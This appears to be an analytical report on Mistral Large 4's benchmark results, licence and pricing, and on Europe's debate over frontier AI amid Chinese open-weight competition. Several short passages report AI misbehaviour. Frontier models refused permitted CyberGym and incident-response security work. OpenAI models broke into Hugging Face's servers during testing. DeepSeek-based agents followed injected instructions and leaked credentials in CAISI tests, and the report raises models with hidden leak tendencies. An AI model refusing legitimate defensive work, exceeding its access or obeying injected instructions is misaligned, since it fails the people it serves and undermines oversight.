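| Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 50% | 51% | 36% | 57% | 41% |
| CyberGym-E2E (one part of the Cyber Index) | 82% | 79% | 29% | 76% | – |

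Large 4's coding improved a lot, but whether it now leads the open-weight models depends on the test. It came first on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode by very small margins. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 66 tasks in its current version of Terminal-Bench and 132 in its version of FrontierCode, so a lead of one percentage point on the first or 0.4 points on the second amounts to less than one task.

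Artificial Analysis also combines three coding tests into a Coding Agent Index, and accounts of Large 4's result conflict. Nolan reports Mistral as saying that Large 4 narrowly beat every other open model. Mistral's announcement gives a score of 48% and describes Large 4 as "effectively tied with the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3". Mistral would hardly have called GLM-5.3 the leading model if Large 4 had clearly beaten it, so Large 4 was probably level with it or slightly behind. Mistral has a stronger claim on efficiency, because Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. The preview scored higher, at 49.8%, which Mistral said put it ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, but that score averaged a different set of tests, so the difference doesn't indicate a decline.

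The claim to lead in cybersecurity is weaker. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". But Large 4 scores 51% on Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. The extra training hardly changed that score, and the final version did slightly worse than the preview on CyberGym.

CyberGym also partly measures whether models are willing to help. Models must reproduce a real security flaw and then repair it, and Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Refusals may also explain GLM-5.3's 29%, since the related GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74%. A model that accepts such work is useful to people defending software, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean it is more skilled than one that refuses.

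On broader tests, the extra training made little difference. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the final version 26 and the preview 25 on the rebuilt Intelligence Index. The preview's earlier score of 38 came from the old index and isn't comparable. Terminal-Bench made up 10% of the new index at its launch, so a 13-point gain there would add about 1.3 points, enough to account for the whole improvement. Large 4's 26 is 20 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Among models whose weights were already available, Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 highest.

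The final version of Large 4 cost $2.06 per task to run, down from $4.21 for the preview. If the preview cost over four times as much as comparable open models, the final version would still cost about twice as much as they did. This is a rough estimate, because Artificial Analysis changed its tasks between the two measurements.

Maier describes Large 4's licence as a modified MIT licence that lets companies use and change the model commercially but requires a separate agreement to offer it to others as a service. Mistral had not attached this condition to Large 3, and R1's ordinary MIT licence did not include it either.

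Nineteen months after Mensch's promise, Mistral had a model that beat DeepSeek's in some coding tests and in human preference, but not overall. Maier reports that Mistral's model card describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model from the West, but behind the leading Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis listed no newer Mistral flagship in early December 2026.

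## How did Chinese competition shape Mistral's case for open weights and European investment?

Once Chinese labs were giving away stronger models, Mistral couldn't win customers by offering the best downloadable model. It began selling itself as the Western alternative, a supplier that businesses could trust and whose models no government could switch off. Chinese competition had less effect on Mistral's appeals for European investment. Mensch first used DeepSeek as proof that a smaller company could compete and later named China as a rival, but he worried more about dependence on the United States.

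### What Mistral gives away and what it sells

In January 2025 Mistral promised a gradual return to Apache 2.0 but said it would keep selling some models. For most of that year it gave away smaller models and charged for stronger ones. The exception was Large 3, its biggest model, which it released on the most permissive terms. Ten months later it put Large 4 under a licence of its own.

| Model | Release | Terms |
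|---|---|---|
| Small 3 | January 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Magistral Medium | June 2025 | Closed |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Modified MIT licence |

According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI site, the licence's hosting restriction applies only to companies that let customers reach a model over the internet and give them real control over the inputs, settings or training data. Such companies need Mistral's agreement for any commercial use of Large 4, not just for hosting it. A bank can therefore run Large 4 for its own staff, and a software firm can build it into a product, without Mistral's agreement. The licence doesn't define how freely customers may write their own prompts before a product counts as hosting.

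The exception matters because few companies can run Large 4 themselves. It needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or four GB300s for a compressed version. Most users will have to rent access, and any company that sells that access needs Mistral's permission. That requirement protects the business Mensch considers most profitable. "Today, the cloud is artificial intelligence," he told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* (2026). He argued that storage and virtual machines bring in little profit, while customers pay well for turning electricity into tokens.

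The restriction also puts Mistral at a disadvantage. Moonshot asks companies that host its Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement only once their group's revenue reaches $20 million. A small European cloud company can therefore sell access to a leading Chinese model without a separate agreement, but needs one to sell access to Mistral's.

Mistral also had to compete on price. It listed the final version of Large 4 at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, about half what it had charged for the preview. KIberblick reports that Large 4 cost $2.06 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with $5.01 for GLM-5.3 and $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

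At least one customer, the German search engine Ecosia, left Mistral for Chinese models. It had moved from OpenAI to Mistral in May 2026 and had replaced Mistral by early October. TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it now uses Qwen, GLM, Kimi and other models through a German platform, Melious. Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, complained of overloaded servers and disappointing quality, and said the switch had roughly halved costs. *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (杨, 2026) reports that he also called Mistral's model a full year behind its competitors. Mistral had released the Large 4 preview only days before these reports, so Kroll was presumably judging older models. A single customer doesn't show a trend, but Ecosia had chosen Mistral as a European alternative and then found that a European company could supply Chinese models for less.

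### Access that no one can cut off

Mistral's other customers include the French armed forces, the carmaker Stellantis and the energy company TotalEnergies. These customers may care less about price. Pierre Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they fear losing access to closed models.

They had seen this happen in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension began on 12 June and lasted 18 days, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Europe's AI debate. Stock argued that with open weights, "it's impossible to cut off access".

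He is right about the weights, because a company that has downloaded Large 4 can keep using it whatever Washington, Paris or Mistral decides. But a customer who rents the model from Mistral still depends on Mistral's servers, and anyone who runs it on their own hardware needs chips from an American company, whose exports Washington can restrict.

Chinese open weights offer the same protection, as an incident in July showed. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing, Hugging Face's team tried to respond using Anthropic's models. Those models refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. Continuity is a good reason for choosing open weights, but not for choosing Mistral's over Z.ai's.

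### Are Chinese weights riskier?

Stock gave Nolan two reasons to distrust Chinese models in particular. China might restrict their export, and someone could alter a model so that it leaked secrets from a company's systems.

His own point about downloaded weights rebuts much of the first warning. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the software company Kilo, recommends that Europe copy the best open weights now, because any limits from Beijing would probably apply only to future models. China did propose export controls on 23 AI technologies that October, but AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. The remaining risk is that a company relying on Qwen or GLM could stop receiving new versions. Because these models improve quickly, that could matter a good deal within a year or two, though the company could then switch to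 another model.

Mistral's customers face a milder form of the same risk. KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) notes that when Mistral announced Large 4 in early October, it promised the weights by the end of the month but didn't name a licence. Developers had to wait to learn what they could do with the model. Mistral released the weights on schedule, but it alone controlled that decision.

The warning about leaks is harder to dismiss. Weights can't send data anywhere by themselves, but a company may connect a model to its files, email and internal software so it can work as an agent. A model with a hidden tendency to leak secrets could then do real damage. Nobody can yet rule out such a tendency by inspecting a model's weights, whether the model comes from Mistral or DeepSeek. Mistral says that Large 4, which it trained in Europe, has a "clear lineage from inception to release". That may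 reassure customers, but at the release they had to take Mistral's word for it because the company had not yet published the detailed technical report.

The best public test of the danger is a September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, including an updated R1, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had inserted into their tasks. In simulations, some of the hijacked agents sent out users' login details. They leaked this information because they had been tricked, which is evidence of poor security rather than the deliberate tampering that Stock described. CAISI compared DeepSeek only with American models, so its results don't show that Mistral's are any safer.

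Mistral's legal position is a better argument. A European customer can enforce a contract with Mistral in a European court, and KIberblick accepts that the legal framework makes a real difference to which authorities can demand access to data. But a German company that hosts a Chinese model can offer a similar contract for its own service.

People who want developers to demonstrate safety before releasing weights object that if no one can cut off access to a model, no one can withdraw it from criminals either. Mistral answers that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 51%. The gap between Kimi and DeepSeek suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its safety. Mistral's figure describes Large 4 as released, and anyone with the weights can retrain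 it to refuse less. Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 might make attacks on other people's systems easier, KIberblick reports, and planned to strengthen its safeguards over the following months. People who had already downloaded the model won't get those changes unless they install a new version.

### The argument for spending more

Mensch sought large investments even while he praised DeepSeek's frugality. In February 2025, the month he said that competing "doesn't take $100 billion", he also announced that Mistral would put several billion euros into a data centre in Essonne, south of Paris. At that point, DeepSeek served as proof that Europe could compete.

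Mistral later set out what it wanted from governments in a white paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*. The document has no date, but it cites Eurostat figures from December 2025. Its 22 measures include these:

- Public buyers in strategic sectors would favour suppliers under European control, unless no suitable one existed.
- Governments would commit in advance to buying computing capacity from European providers.
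- Businesses would get a 20% tax credit for using certified European AI infrastructure, or 30% if they were small or in a strategic sector.
- Developers who train models in the EU would have to use certified European infrastructure above a certain amount of computing.
- AI companies would pay a levy on their revenue and in return couldn't be held liable for training on material from the public web.
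- Skilled AI workers would get a visa within 15 working days.

Mistral sells both models and computing capacity, so it would gain directly from the first three. In the white paper, Mistral mentions China only a few times, alongside the United States, as a competitor or a richer source of venture capital. It complains mainly about foreign control of Europe's digital infrastructure. The preference for European suppliers depends on who owns the bidder, so a German company that hosts Chinese models such as Qwen could apparently qualify.

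By 2026 Mensch was presenting China more clearly as a rival. The Stack reports that he joined the heads of SAP, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens in an op-ed calling on policymakers and technology companies to work together so that Europe would not fall behind China and the US. They complained that Europe was still debating regulation while others were putting AI into robots and other physical systems.

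On 12 May Mensch told the French deputies that the next two years would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of the value AI creates or became a customer of American and Chinese suppliers. This deadline is hard to reconcile with his view in 2025 that no start-up could stay on top for long. If any lead is brief, Europe should get another chance. Mensch would probably answer that cloud companies keep customers much longer than model builders keep a lead. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the deadline is two years.

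He also told the deputies that Mistral had 1,000 employees, aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and was spending €1 billion on research and development that year. Even if it met its target, its revenue would only about cover its research spending, so it needed investors to pay for expansion. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, up from the €12 billion Mensch had given in May.

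Mensch made his fullest argument on 15 October in the essay "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called leaving the most advanced models to the US and China "a fundamental mistake". He wrote that European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and that whoever owns a closed model can set its price, restrict its uses and withdraw versions. Mistral planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more money.

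Nearly all of this concerns American companies, but one passage applies mainly to Chinese ones, since they make most of the best open-weight models. Mensch conceded that Europeans can download, inspect and run open models, but argued that those who don't contribute their own have no say in what comes next, when, or under what licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote. In 2025 he had described other companies' openness as a benefit to everyone, Mistral included. The two positions are compatible because both times he assumed that Mistral would contribute as well as borrow. But Chinese labs had since moved ahead, and Europeans could now do without Mistral's contribution.

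His remark about $100 billion is also compatible with the later spending, at least literally, since Mistral's research budget for 2026 is about 1% of that sum. Some of the new capacity will presumably go to serving customers, and a company can train a model cheaply and still need many chips to run it for a large market. That explanation is adequate if Mistral only has to build good models that European businesses control, but less so if Europe needs models as good as the best American ones, the usual meaning of "frontier". Large 4 is well behind those, and by seeking six times the computing capacity, Mistral has more or less accepted that efficient methods alone won't close the gap.

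### Does Europe need frontier models of its own?

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in September 2026 that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the most advanced technology, according to Huxiu. Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Commission adviser, likewise argued for concentrating on productivity. Huxiu reports that only 20% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. Companies that use no AI won't gain much from a slightly better model. Mistral cites the same 20% in its white paper and concludes that governments should steer companies towards European AI. The figure is a good reason to encourage adoption, but it isn't evidence that the models should be European.

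Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, calls a competitive European frontier lab wishful thinking. Legora runs entirely on models it buys from others and was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion. Junestrand conceded that getting the latest models later than American companies is a competitive disadvantage. KIberblick points out that both sides are defending their own businesses.

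The Commission still gives European models some support. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. At 400 billion parameters, it would be smaller than Large 3.

Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* argues that Europe should aim for the most useful models, which needn't be the most powerful. Kroll thinks Chinese open models make this easier, because Europe missed the first phase of model development but can now use increasingly strong open models without spending billions to train its own. He also doubts that Mistral is truly sovereign, because it relies on international investors. Mensch had told the deputies that foreigners held less than 30% of Mistral's capital, but that figure predates the September round.

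Mensch answered on 20 October that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and that applications built on American or Chinese models would give it a "big trade balance problem". Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, agreed. He said software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that this money goes to the US. The trade argument is sound for closed American models but weak for Chinese open ones, because their weights are generally free to download and European companies can supply them, as a German company does for Ecosia.

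Mensch's argument about dependence holds up better. Huxiu, which largely sides with him, compares Mistral to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built although America's GPS was free. Galileo was late and over budget, but it let Europe refuse terms it didn't like. Huxiu suggests Mistral could likewise be worth having as a reliable second-best that keeps prices down. Chinese open models already push prices down, so Mistral's extra value would be as insurance in case Beijing, or the Chinese labs themselves, stopped their release. This case is more modest than Mensch's and fits what Mistral has achieved so far.

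Matching the leaders would cost far more. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, and concludes that mid-sized economies probably can't reach the frontier alone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* that a coalition including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants to raise Europe's share to 15% by 2030. Europe would have to triple its share while American and Chinese companies keep adding capacity.

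Another proposal is to secure access to American models by offering the large cloud companies cheap energy and faster permits. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the assumption that Europe should make almost any concession for this access. KIberblick argues that a company in Cologne using a model from Paris still relies on someone else's model, and that companies should worry less about where a model comes from than about what it would cost to leave it. They can write software that works with several models and keep ready a replacement that they could run themselves.
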